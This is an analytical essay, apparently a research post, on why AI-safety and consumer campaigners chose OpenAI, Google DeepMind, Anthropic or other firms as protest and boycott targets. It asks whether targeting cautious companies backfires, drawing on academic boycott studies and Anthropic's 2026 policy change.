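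In *Quit ChatGPT*, a column on the Transcend website, the historian Rutger Bregman argues for targeting one company on the more general ground that the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy. His example is Montgomery, Alabama, where Black residents in 1955 began a 381-day boycott of the city's buses rather than trying to end all segregation at once. But Montgomery's bus company ran the segregated buses itself, so the company the boycotters blamed was also the one they could hurt. TechRadar doubted that quitting ChatGPT was easy, since people who rely on it for work would miss it more than a brand of drink.

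New events gave QuitGPT more reasons to keep targeting OpenAI. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the backlash intensified after Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, when OpenAI took over the military work. The campaign issued another statement a few months later, after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed paperwork for a possible stock market listing. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports that by then the campaign was complaining that OpenAI had accumulated too much power and political influence.

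Fame probably influenced campaigners' choices at every stage. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* that most people outside the technology hubs who can name an AI company will name OpenAI. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house, Nolan suggested that Altman might be suffering the consequences of being the industry's best-known figure.

Stop AI had a legal reason for blockading OpenAI. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organiser said members would keep blocking the company's gate until a court held them in custody. They would then plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. The organiser hoped that if they won, they might be free to block other AI offices and data centres.

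That was optimistic, because climate activists have had mixed results with the same defence, as the organiser acknowledged, and one jury's acquittal does not bind other courts. The plan would have worked equally well at any AI company's gate, so it explains the blockade better than the choice of OpenAI.

### Google DeepMind

PauseAI's complaint against Google DeepMind in 2025 was much narrower. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses the company of breaking two of them:

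- Commitment I: assess a model's risks before deploying it, and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- Commitment VIII: explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing the risks.

On 25 March 2025, Google made its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, available to anyone for free. It did not publish a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. A Google product head told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that a model card would follow at the full launch.

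The missing model card became a public controversy on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google appeared to have broken promises made to the US government and at international summits. Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had been involved. It published a short model card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

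On 30 June, PauseAI protested outside DeepMind's London office. It had expected more than 100 people and afterwards called the event its biggest protest yet. In PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the group made three demands:

1. Treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
3. For each release, say which government agencies and outside testers were involved, and when they did their testing.

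PauseAI ultimately wants a moratorium on frontier AI development, but at this protest it asked only for Google to keep its word. It argued that if companies could ignore their commitments while the risks were fairly low, it would be hard to hold them to account when the risks were much greater. It did not argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a grave danger, and said that current models could not cause mass destruction.

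The group then took the same three demands to politicians. Its volunteers emailed their MPs, and on 29 August it published an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and argued that calling a model experimental did not excuse Google from its obligations. Press reports put the number of signatories at 60, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. They include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the Westminster, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

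Google denied breaking any promise. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK institute and other outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the release on 25 March.

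Google eventually supplied much of the information PauseAI had demanded about this model, but through a magazine and five months late. It is less clear whether Google broke its promises, because commitment I lets companies decide when outside evaluation is appropriate and commitment VIII sets no deadline for an explanation. PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of commitment I, but considered Google's silence about governments an explicit violation of commitment VIII. The strongest evidence for PauseAI's position is that Google did not answer when reporters asked. The claim that the release was experimental is also hard to accept, because Google had offered the model to all its free users within days.

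*One year of PauseAI UK*, the British group's review of its own work, points out that Google gave the UK institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. This was a couple of months after the letter. Google may have been responding to the criticism, or it may have already planned to give access.

Other companies had done similar things. TIME noted that xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first model card. Nolan added that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

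When TIME asked about these other cases, Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group was concerned about them too but had focused on Google's broken promise because the company was nearby. DeepMind has its headquarters in London. PauseAI's page for the protest does not give this reason.

PauseAI also had more people than usual in London in June 2025, when it held its first conference there with around 60 volunteers from around the world. According to the review, people who sign up for a conference are easy to recruit for a protest, and the group has used its events for this purpose.

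PauseAI had accused DeepMind of failing to keep its word, but Michaël Trazzi had other reasons for starting a hunger strike outside the company that September. He wanted to support Guido Reichstadter, who was already on hunger strike at Anthropic. He also thought that Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could reasonably agree to a conditional pause, given his public statements on AI safety.

### Anthropic

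When Reichstadter began his strike at Anthropic, he said that the company and its competitors were endangering everyone by racing to build more powerful AI. His public statement did not explain why he had chosen Anthropic over the others. Trazzi offered an explanation in an online discussion a few hours before starting his own strike. He agreed that Anthropic was the more safety-conscious company and that it would make more sense, at first glance, to protest against the most reckless ones. But he gave five reasons why Anthropic might be a good choice:

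- Stop AI's members had already got into trouble at OpenAI, including by chaining themselves to its entrance, so security there would probably have removed a hunger striker sooner.
- Many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a hunger striker at the door would start more arguments inside the company.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often spoken publicly about the risks of AI and would look inconsistent if he treated a striker badly.
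- Reichstadter was more likely to get a meeting with Anthropic's leaders than with OpenAI's.
- The strike could start at Anthropic and spread to other companies.

To support the point about employees, Trazzi cited SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. He believed the main pressures on Anthropic over the bill came from its safety-minded staff and from Amazon, one of its investors.

Most of Trazzi's five reasons are arguments that Anthropic was likely to be responsive (a high p). The point about Amodei resembles the case against Ford, whose environmental pledge gave campaigners a standard to hold it to. But Trazzi was defending a choice Reichstadter had already made. A critic who had talked to Reichstadter before the strike thought he was doing what felt right in an emergency and had no clear plan for changing the company. The five reasons are therefore better evidence of why other campaigners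 supported the choice than of why Reichstadter made it.

Choosing Anthropic also limited the strike's publicity. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* objected that Anthropic was not the most famous company neglecting AI safety, and expected the strike to attract mainly people who already agreed with it.

By March 2026, campaigners could accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise too, because it had removed a commitment to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more powerful models. Trazzi (2026) mentioned this in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* when he announced that month's march to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The march also followed from the strike at DeepMind. Stop The AI Race wrote on its event page that, since Hassabis had said he was open to a conditional pause, it was now the turn of Altman, Musk and Amodei.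 The organisers quoted Amodei's remark at Davos that he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible.

In September, Trazzi took a friendlier approach, inviting OpenAI and Anthropic employees to join a march from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall. Altman and Amodei had both just called for the government to help control the pace of AI development, but the federal government had not responded, so the march would ask the city to step in.

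The next big protest against Anthropic took place on 19 November 2026, the day the company went public in what KQED described as the largest public offering ever. More than 100 people gathered in San Francisco to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. They feared it would accelerate progress towards a superintelligence that nobody could control. Some wanted Anthropic and other AI companies to impose the ban themselves, although Anthropic could stop only its own work on such systems.

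Anthropic's own warnings had given the protesters useful material. The company had written on its website that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In its paperwork for the listing, it also warned that advanced AI systems could act on their own and, without proper safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Pho saw the demonstration as a reminder that Anthropic had invoked the end of the world on its way to a trillion-dollar valuation. However, companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks, so the warning in the listing paperwork is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it may appear.

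Some people at the protest knew the industry well. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had resigned in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, spoke. By 2:30 p.m., most of the crowd had left and the police had handcuffed four people for blocking the front doors. One of them was Reichstadter, who had gone on hunger strike at the same company the year before. The police said they would give all four a ticket and a court date, then release them.

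The protesters' demand would have suited OpenAI or Google DeepMind just as well, so the listing explains why they chose Anthropic that day. The listing also made the protest newsworthy. At least four local outlets covered it, including KQED and Pho's outlet, Mission Local, although the crowd was little more than 100 people. The headlines *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) and *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) both tied the protest to the listing.

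### Have xAI, Meta and Chinese developers escaped?

Campaigners have protested less often at xAI and Meta, but they have not ignored them. The organisers of four marches in London and San Francisco in 2026 published these routes:

| March | Companies on the route |
|---|---|
| London, 28 February | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| San Francisco, 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI |
| San Francisco, 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
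| San Francisco, 17 September (planned) | OpenAI, Anthropic, then City Hall |

OpenAI was on every route, Anthropic on three, and Google on two. Meta and xAI were each on one, and no route included a Chinese developer. Campbell confirmed that the March protesters set off for xAI after leaving Anthropic.

Office location explains much of the choice. The organisers said the March event would go to "every major AI lab in San Francisco", and scheduled the three stops an hour apart. In London, Google and Meta both have offices around King's Cross. PauseAI (2026) called on the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to support a pause, but the London march went past Meta and not Anthropic.

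QuitGPT's point about Grok explains why nobody would bother to organise a boycott of xAI, but not why marchers would stay away, since they do not need the company to have many customers. Stop the AI Race replaced xAI with Google on its July route, and Trazzi gave no reason for the change in the announcement. If campaigners had chosen targets solely by their records on safety reports, xAI would have been a stronger candidate than Google in the summer of 2025.

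Stop the AI Race asks companies to pause only if developers in China also stop, but it has not visited those developers. The most likely reason is distance, since the group's supporters are in California and Britain. The Chinese authorities also tightly restrict protest, and a Chinese chief executive would have little reason to respond to protesters in San Francisco.

### Which reasons point to which company?

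| Reason | Companies it points to |
|---|---|
| Blame for harmful conduct | OpenAI, over donations and government work; xAI, which QuitGPT considered worse |
| Leverage over customers | OpenAI |
| Leverage through sympathetic staff or executives | Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Visibility | OpenAI |
| Broken promises | Google DeepMind, over safety reports; OpenAI, over its nonprofit mission; Anthropic, over its pause commitment |
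| Convenience | Google DeepMind in London; Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco |
| Timing | Anthropic in November 2026; OpenAI when reports of its filing appeared |

OpenAI's visibility and many customers make it the natural target for a consumer boycott. Campaigners who hope to persuade insiders have more reason to choose Anthropic or DeepMind, because a company with many customers may have no particular sympathy for the cause.

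Campaigners can accuse a company of breaking promises only if it has made some, so a developer that published no safety policy and signed no commitments would avoid this accusation, however dangerous its models. This partly explains why companies that talk about safety attract protesters who want more of it. It also fits King and McDonnell's finding that companies that made more claims about their social responsibility faced more boycotts.

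Campaigners can blame one company more than the others only when they object to something it did and the others did not, such as the Brockmans' donation. Those who believe that every frontier AI company is helping to endanger humanity have little reason to blame one more than another, so a nearby office or a newsworthy date can easily decide which one they target. Convenience probably matters more than campaigners' public statements suggest, because an accusation sounds weaker if they admit they chose the company for being close by.

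## Does protesting against the more careful company backfire?

Suppose one AI developer publishes a safety policy and warns the public about the risks of its own products, while a rival does neither. Campaigners then protest at the first company because its staff seem sympathetic or because it has broken a promise. Executives at both companies can conclude that promising less and admitting less gives protesters less to use against them. The next safety policy will be vaguer, lawyers will cut the next warning, and the careful company will lose time and staff to its less careful rival.

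Because this worry is about incentives, a campaigner could be right that Anthropic is endangering people and still make the industry worse by protesting there. There is some precedent in Global Exchange's campaign to press Starbucks to sell fair-trade coffee. Baron and Diermeier cite the business scholar Paul Argenti, who interviewed the group and concluded that truly responsible companies are more likely to face such attacks. His interviews suggested that Starbucks made a better target than a larger company with no interest in social responsibility.

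### Why a company might wait

Baron and Diermeier model this worry formally. In the worked example where the company has a 50% chance of being responsive, campaigners demand a change of 1, threaten harm of 0.5 and expect a net gain of 0.25.

A company that expects a campaign can try to avert it by changing early. Campaigners do as well from a voluntary change of 0.25 as from a campaign, because they get it for certain and spend nothing. The company does better, because a campaign would leave it 0.5 worse off whether it conceded or refused. It would accept a change of up to 0.5, so any early change between 0.25 and 0.5 leaves both sides at least as well off as a campaign would.

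But once the company has changed, campaigners can make the same threat again, offer the same reward and demand a further change of 1.

| What the company does | What campaigners do | Total change | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Campaign | 1 if it concedes, 0 if it refuses | 0.5 |
| Changes early by 0.25 | Leave it alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Changes early by 0.25 | Campaign anyway | 1.25 if it concedes, 0.25 if it refuses | 0.75 |

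Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side commits first and the other takes advantage. Unless the company trusts campaigners to stop at 0.25, it gains nothing by changing early, so it will wait for the campaign, even though an early change could have suited everyone.

AI companies have good reason to fear that meeting one demand will lead to a larger one. PauseAI asked Google DeepMind only for prompt and complete safety reports, but it ultimately wants a moratorium on frontier AI development.

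Some companies may go further and try to look worse than they are. Baron and Diermeier suppose that companies are either hard or soft, and that campaigners have to guess which from their behavior. In the worked example, the two kinds are equally common, and a soft company has an 80% chance of yielding while a hard one has a 20% chance. Campaigners who recognise a soft company will threaten harm of 2. If every soft company imitates the hard ones, campaigners can't tell them apart, so they assume a 50% chance of yielding and threaten 0.5. Acting tough therefore reduces the threatened harm by 1.5, and a soft company will do it if the act costs less than that.

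Baron and Diermeier's examples of acting tough include fighting shareholder resolutions, suing regulators and, for oil companies, backing a lobby group that opposed strong action on global warming. Many of these tactics are harmful in themselves. An AI developer could similarly oppose state safety laws or withhold test results it would otherwise have published. Developers already have commercial reasons to do both, so it would be hard to tell whether protests had encouraged them.

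### When companies compete to be left alone

The same model also contains a reply. Suppose two companies are identical and campaigners can target only one. Each company then just has to look like a worse target than the other, and doesn't need a promise from the campaigners.

If one company offers a change of 0.1, the other can offer 0.2. The bidding continues until each has changed by 0.5, the point at which going further would be worse for the company than a campaign. Baron and Diermeier compare this to an auction for the chance to avoid a campaign. The two changes add up to 1. If neither company changed early, a campaign against one of them would have a 50% chance of producing a change of 1, or 0.5 on average, so the threat of a campaign produces twice as much change as the campaign would.

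Baron and Diermeier make a stronger claim in their 2005 draft. They write that each company would change by more than the campaign would have demanded. With these numbers, however, each would change by 0.5, while the campaign would have demanded 1. Their argument holds for the total change across both companies. It also assumes that a company that refuses on principle to give in to a campaign would still be willing to change before one began.

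Both companies would be better off if neither had started bidding, and one of them may face a campaign anyway, so they have a reason to agree on a common standard instead. American forest products companies did this through the Sustainable Forest Initiative, which over 90 per cent of the industry association's members joined. Citigroup and three other banks drew up the Equator Principles, rules for financing projects in ecologically sensitive areas, while the Rainforest Action Network was campaigning against the banks. A common standard can improve the worst companies' conduct, but it can also stop the best from doing more than it requires.

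The auction works only if campaigners avoid targeting the company that does more. But Michaël Trazzi supported the hunger strike at Anthropic because he thought its safety-minded staff and outspoken chief executive made it a better place to protest. When campaigners choose targets for those reasons, a company that hires worried people and speaks frankly about risk becomes a more attractive target. So the model can support either side, depending on how campaigners choose.

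### Did repeated targeting make companies more hostile?

McDonnell and colleagues followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 to find out how activism changed them. They counted the boycotts and shareholder proposals on social issues that each company faced. They also recorded when each company first published a social responsibility report and when it first assigned a board committee to oversee social responsibility.

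McDonnell and colleagues also used the shareholder proposals to measure how companies treated activists. A company could agree to a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, for permission to leave it off the ballot. The researchers counted these responses as receptive, neutral and hostile, respectively, and combined them into a score from −1, for a company that fought every proposal, to 1, for a company that agreed to every one.

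Contrary to the objection, companies under pressure disclosed more. Each additional challenge raised a company's odds of issuing its first social responsibility report the next year by about 16 per cent, and its odds of forming a new board committee by about 26 per cent.

McDonnell and colleagues then compared 121 cases in which a company took one of these steps with 121 similar companies that had not. From the year before the step to the year after, the first group's receptivity rose by 0.232 relative to the second group's. The gap was still 0.212 four years after the step. Their main example is Nike, which resisted complaints about sweatshops for years, introduced both the report and the committee in 2001, and later became one of the most receptive companies in its industry.

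A gap of 0.232 is large on a scale where the average score was about 0.18. But more than half of it came from the comparison companies, whose receptivity fell by 0.147. Receptivity rose by only about 0.09 at the companies that took the steps. The reports and committees may have done more to prevent a decline in receptivity than to increase it.

Agreeing to a shareholder proposal is also a modest improvement. Outside ratings of the companies' social responsibility did not clearly rise after they took these steps. Other researchers had reported that companies were excluding more proposals. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that some companies may have opened up, received many new proposals and then restricted access again, which would support the objection.

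Hostility offered companies no obvious protection, however. Companies with a hostile record faced an average of 1.46 social proposals and 0.22 boycotts a year, compared with 0.63 and 0.08 for receptive companies and 0.30 and 0.03 for neutral ones. Hostile companies were also the largest and the most often in the news, which could explain much of the difference. Still, these figures support neutrality more than hostility as a way to avoid activists.

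### Is Anthropic really the more careful company?

Campaigners have less to lose from a backfire if the company they target was never very careful. Some critics within the AI safety movement think this is true of Anthropic, and that its reputation protects it from scrutiny it deserves. They point out that some of its founders helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which led other companies to build bigger models. They also say that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors the impression that it would not push the frontier, and that it later released models that did. In their view, its good reputation lets Anthropic recruit talented people who would refuse to work for a company they trusted less, and a protest would correct that misplaced trust.

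Anthropic's defenders reply that much safety research requires access to the most capable models, so it is better to have a cautious company at the frontier than to leave the frontier to everyone else. They don't see how a slowdown at Anthropic would lead to a global one, and they think protesters are undermining one of the best hopes for a good outcome.

Anthropic's defenders can also point to its influence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. These frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. This does not refute the critics, because a company can raise the industry's standards and also speed up the race.

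A third group would judge any AI company by its lobbying. A company that makes a sacrifice alone may lose its market without doing much to reduce the problem, but it can lobby for rules that bind its rivals too. Campaigners who used this test would not penalise a company for candour or voluntary promises, so they would largely avoid the backfire problem.

The test doesn't settle the argument about Anthropic, though. Critics accuse the company of working to weaken state safety bills, while defenders think it has supported regulation more than other developers. Williams and Freund are sympathetic to Anthropic on many points, but they write that by its own logic it should push harder for strong rules.

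### Anthropic's February 2026 policy change

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause AI development if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, a promise that had helped earn it a reputation for caution. The promise was part of its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked levels of AI capability to the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case.

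The promise always had exceptions. At first, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

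Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It now lists security strong enough to stop hackers working for a government from stealing its models only as a recommendation for the industry.

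Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
- Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safety measures.

Anthropic also added a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, and it kept the appendix of commitments related to competitors.

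Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.

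None of these reasons concerns protesters. Competition was enough to make a relatively careful company promise less. The timing also makes it unlikely that protesters prompted the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for it for about a year, so he began several months before Guido Reichstadter started his hunger strike outside the company.

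Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw a broken promise, and he asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment and had told the commenter to hold the company to it.

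Even before the change, a comment on *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly. If that is right, the company received years of credit for a stronger promise than it had made, which supports the claim that its reputation shielded it.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it was better for the company to be honest about that than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. They also noted that the change had not lowered any existing safeguards. But they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

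Karnofsky provides some of the most direct evidence for the backfire objection. He complains that many people treat any loosening of the policy as dishonorable, and says that if he had thought about revisions that way, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design at the start. He has an interest in defending the change, but it is plausible that a company will promise less in its first draft if it expects to be held to it.

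Yet he also explains that the policy was meant to work partly through embarrassment, because a company will try hard to meet a standard it has set in public. He believes this made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. There would be little embarrassment if nobody outside the company complained. Critics who punish a company for withdrawing a promise therefore discourage companies from breaking promises, but also from making them, and Anthropic's case does not show which effect is larger.

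The old policy also shows how a penalty can discourage candor. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have required Anthropic to introduce very expensive safeguards or even pause. Williams and Freund point out that this gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Protesters who quote a company's warnings against it add a smaller penalty for candor.

### How campaigners could reduce the problem

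Campaigners can make it safer for a company to move first by publishing their criteria for deciding whether to protest against it. A group that ignored its own criteria would lose credibility with every other company it hoped to influence, so it has a reason to keep its word.

The Rainforest Action Network made a similar arrangement with Citigroup after the bank conceded. Baron and Diermeier describe a "no surprises" agreement. The group would not criticise the bank without telling it first, and the bank would give notice before violating its environmental policies. Citigroup also gave the group confidential progress data every quarter. None of the group's targets ever accepted a legally enforceable agreement, but by 2005 the group had not needed to resume a campaign. A group campaigning against AI companies could offer the same terms, although it could not bind more radical groups.

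Judging companies by whether they keep their promises favors those that have made none. Campaigners could instead count the days between a model's release and the publication of its safety report, and treat a missing report as the worst result.

Naming several companies at once, as Stop the AI Race did in July 2026, keeps a protest from putting one company at a disadvantage to its main rivals. But if campaigners protest at the same companies whatever each has done, no company can avoid protests by improving. A public ranking would make the companies compete to improve again, provided that campaigners protested at the one in last place. That company might be far away or unlikely to yield, so the campaign would have to work mainly through the changes other companies made to stay out of last place.

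Praising a company for its concessions is easier, but may not achieve much. The Rainforest Action Network doubted that its praise helped a company, or that others would change to earn it. Not protesting against a company is a more valuable reward and takes campaigners almost no effort. They can also give partial credit, for instance by welcoming Anthropic's new risk reports while still protesting about the pause commitment. But if they excused every broken promise that came with a good explanation, companies would have little reason to fear breaking one.

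## Can customers and investors force an AI company to change?

Boycotts seldom cost a company much in sales, yet a fair number of companies give in to them. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, tried to explain which ones do. He collected boycotts of large listed American companies that five newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005, and compared the companies that conceded with those that held out.

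According to a summary of the study quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 companies conceded, or about 37 per cent. Scholars Strategy Network puts the rate in the same study at 25 per cent. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* gives 22 per cent for a later study of 210 boycotts, covering 1993 to 2009. The counts may use different definitions of a concession. A quarter is a reasonable estimate for boycotts that reach the national press, and obscure ones probably succeed less often.

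Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of press coverage, and coverage had more effect on companies whose reputations had recently declined. Companies whose sales had been falling were not significantly more likely to concede. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition or join the boycott.

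Boycotters are often not customers. King gives the example of animal rights activists who boycott KFC. Other people denounce a company but keep buying from it out of habit. Lost sales are also hard for executives to interpret because customers who leave rarely say why. Executives can read the complaint in a newspaper article, which also reaches customers, investors, job applicants and officials.

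King's finding about sales concerns only declines before a boycott, so a boycott that itself cut sales might still work. During the 1960 sit-ins against segregated lunch counters in Greensboro, North Carolina, a Woolworth's manager said the protests had cost the store $200,000 and that profits had fallen by half. Woolworth's agreed to integrate. But those protesters hurt sales by making other customers too uncomfortable to come in, and it is hard to deter a chatbot's users that way.

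The finding about the press also warrants caution, because reporters write more about companies that have behaved badly, and those companies have more reason to back down even without a boycott.

### How investors react to protests

King and Sarah Soule studied how investors reacted to 342 protests against listed American companies, all reported in the New York Times between 1962 and 1990. For each protest, they used 239 earlier days of share prices to estimate how the company's shares normally moved with the market. They compared that estimate with how the shares moved from 20 days before the protest to five days after it, starting early because organisers often announce a protest in advance.

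On average, the shares did about 1 per cent worse than expected. When King and Soule removed the 68 protests that coincided with other company news, such as an acquisition or an earnings report, the average shortfall was 0.4 per cent. That is $4 billion for a company worth a trillion dollars, but shares often move by more than 0.4 per cent in a day.

The subject of a protest affected returns far more than its size did. Protests over labor issues lowered returns by about 4 percentage points, and protests over consumer complaints by about 5.6 points. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the New York Times lowered them by another 0.1 points. The number of protesters and the number of groups behind them made no clear difference. Boycotts made no clear difference either, although only 7 percent of the protests had one.

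Companies that the newspaper had already covered heavily suffered less, probably because investors had little left to learn about them. That is discouraging for people protesting against OpenAI or Google, which are in the news every day. Campaigners against AI companies also complain mostly about politics, weapons and public safety, which investors may see as less of a threat to revenue than unhappy customers or workers.

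*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) distinguishes two ways a boycott can harm a company. Market disruption makes it harder for the company to earn or use money, which King measured by share price. Mediated disruption damages its image through third parties such as newspapers, which he measured by the amount of coverage. Demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more coverage but had no effect on the initial share price reaction.

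The Kellogg School of Management reports that shares fell by an average of 0.5 per cent after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. A small rally can therefore be worth holding if reporters cover it.

### QuitGPT and the Pentagon contract

QuitGPT started in January 2026 over the Brockmans' political donations. When TechRadar covered it, the organisers claimed just over 17,000 sign-ups, and OpenAI had not publicly responded. The organisers were claiming 700,000 supporters before the end of February, when a dispute over military contracts brought the campaign far more attention.

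The Defense Department wanted unrestricted access to Anthropic's models and threatened to end a $200 million contract. Dario Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request, according to Farrant in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. The talks broke down on 27 February, and President Trump said he would direct federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would deploy its models on the department's classified network.

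Altman said the department had shown "a deep respect for safety". QuitGPT accused OpenAI of agreeing to "any lawful purpose", which it said included killer robots and mass surveillance.

News reports on the backlash relied heavily on estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the original figures, which measure something much narrower than a loss of customers.

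| Figure | What it measures | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstalls up 295% | US deletions of the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February, compared with Friday | How many people deleted it, or whether they cancelled a subscription |
| Downloads down 13% | New US downloads of ChatGPT on the same two days | Whether existing users left |
| One-star reviews up 775% | New App Store ratings of ChatGPT on that Saturday | Whether the reviewers stopped using it |
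| Claude first in the App Store | Apple's US ranking, which mainly reflects recent downloads | How many people use Claude |
| 2.5 million QuitGPT supporters | Cancellations, pledges and social media shares, by the campaign's own count | How many paying customers left |

A 295 per cent rise means that almost four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, though Lee does not give the actual number of uninstalls. Over the four days to 3 March, average daily uninstalls were 200 per cent above the previous month's level. QuitGPT's organisers say in *Raving Against the Machine* that uninstalls rose by almost 600 per cent, which is about twice the highest increase Lee reports.

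The 13 per cent fall in downloads is less dramatic than it looks because it followed a 14 per cent rise on Friday. It put downloads almost exactly back at Thursday's level, and another fall on Sunday left them about 6 per cent below it.

The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and 5 per cent on Sunday. Some of that drop was probably due to the weekend, since many people use ChatGPT for work or school, and usage was only 2 per cent below the previous week's. On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's.

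### A small share of 900 million users

The television station FOX 4 put ChatGPT's weekly audience at more than 900 million people. If all 2.5 million of QuitGPT's claimed supporters had been users and had left for good, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3 per cent of its audience.

In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, the blogger Alberto imagines a much larger exodus of 10 million users. If 5 per cent of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions and about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4 per cent of the $30 billion in revenue that he says the company was aiming for in 2026.

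QuitGPT's organisers estimate that they directly caused over 200,000 cancellations. At $20 a month each, the price Alberto's figures imply, those cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year. That is about 0.2 per cent of its annualized revenue, which had reached $25 billion by the end of February, according to Platformer. Revenue had been $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, so it grew quickly during the boycott's first weeks, before the Pentagon deal.

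The organisers also say these cancellations took $1.5 billion off OpenAI's market value. OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange at the time, so there was no market price to fall. The organisers assume that investors valued each dollar of yearly subscription revenue at about $31.

By June, the campaign claimed four million supporters. Tom's Guide reported that this total included website signatures and social media shares, so one person could probably add to it several times. It also described ChatGPT as still enormously popular.

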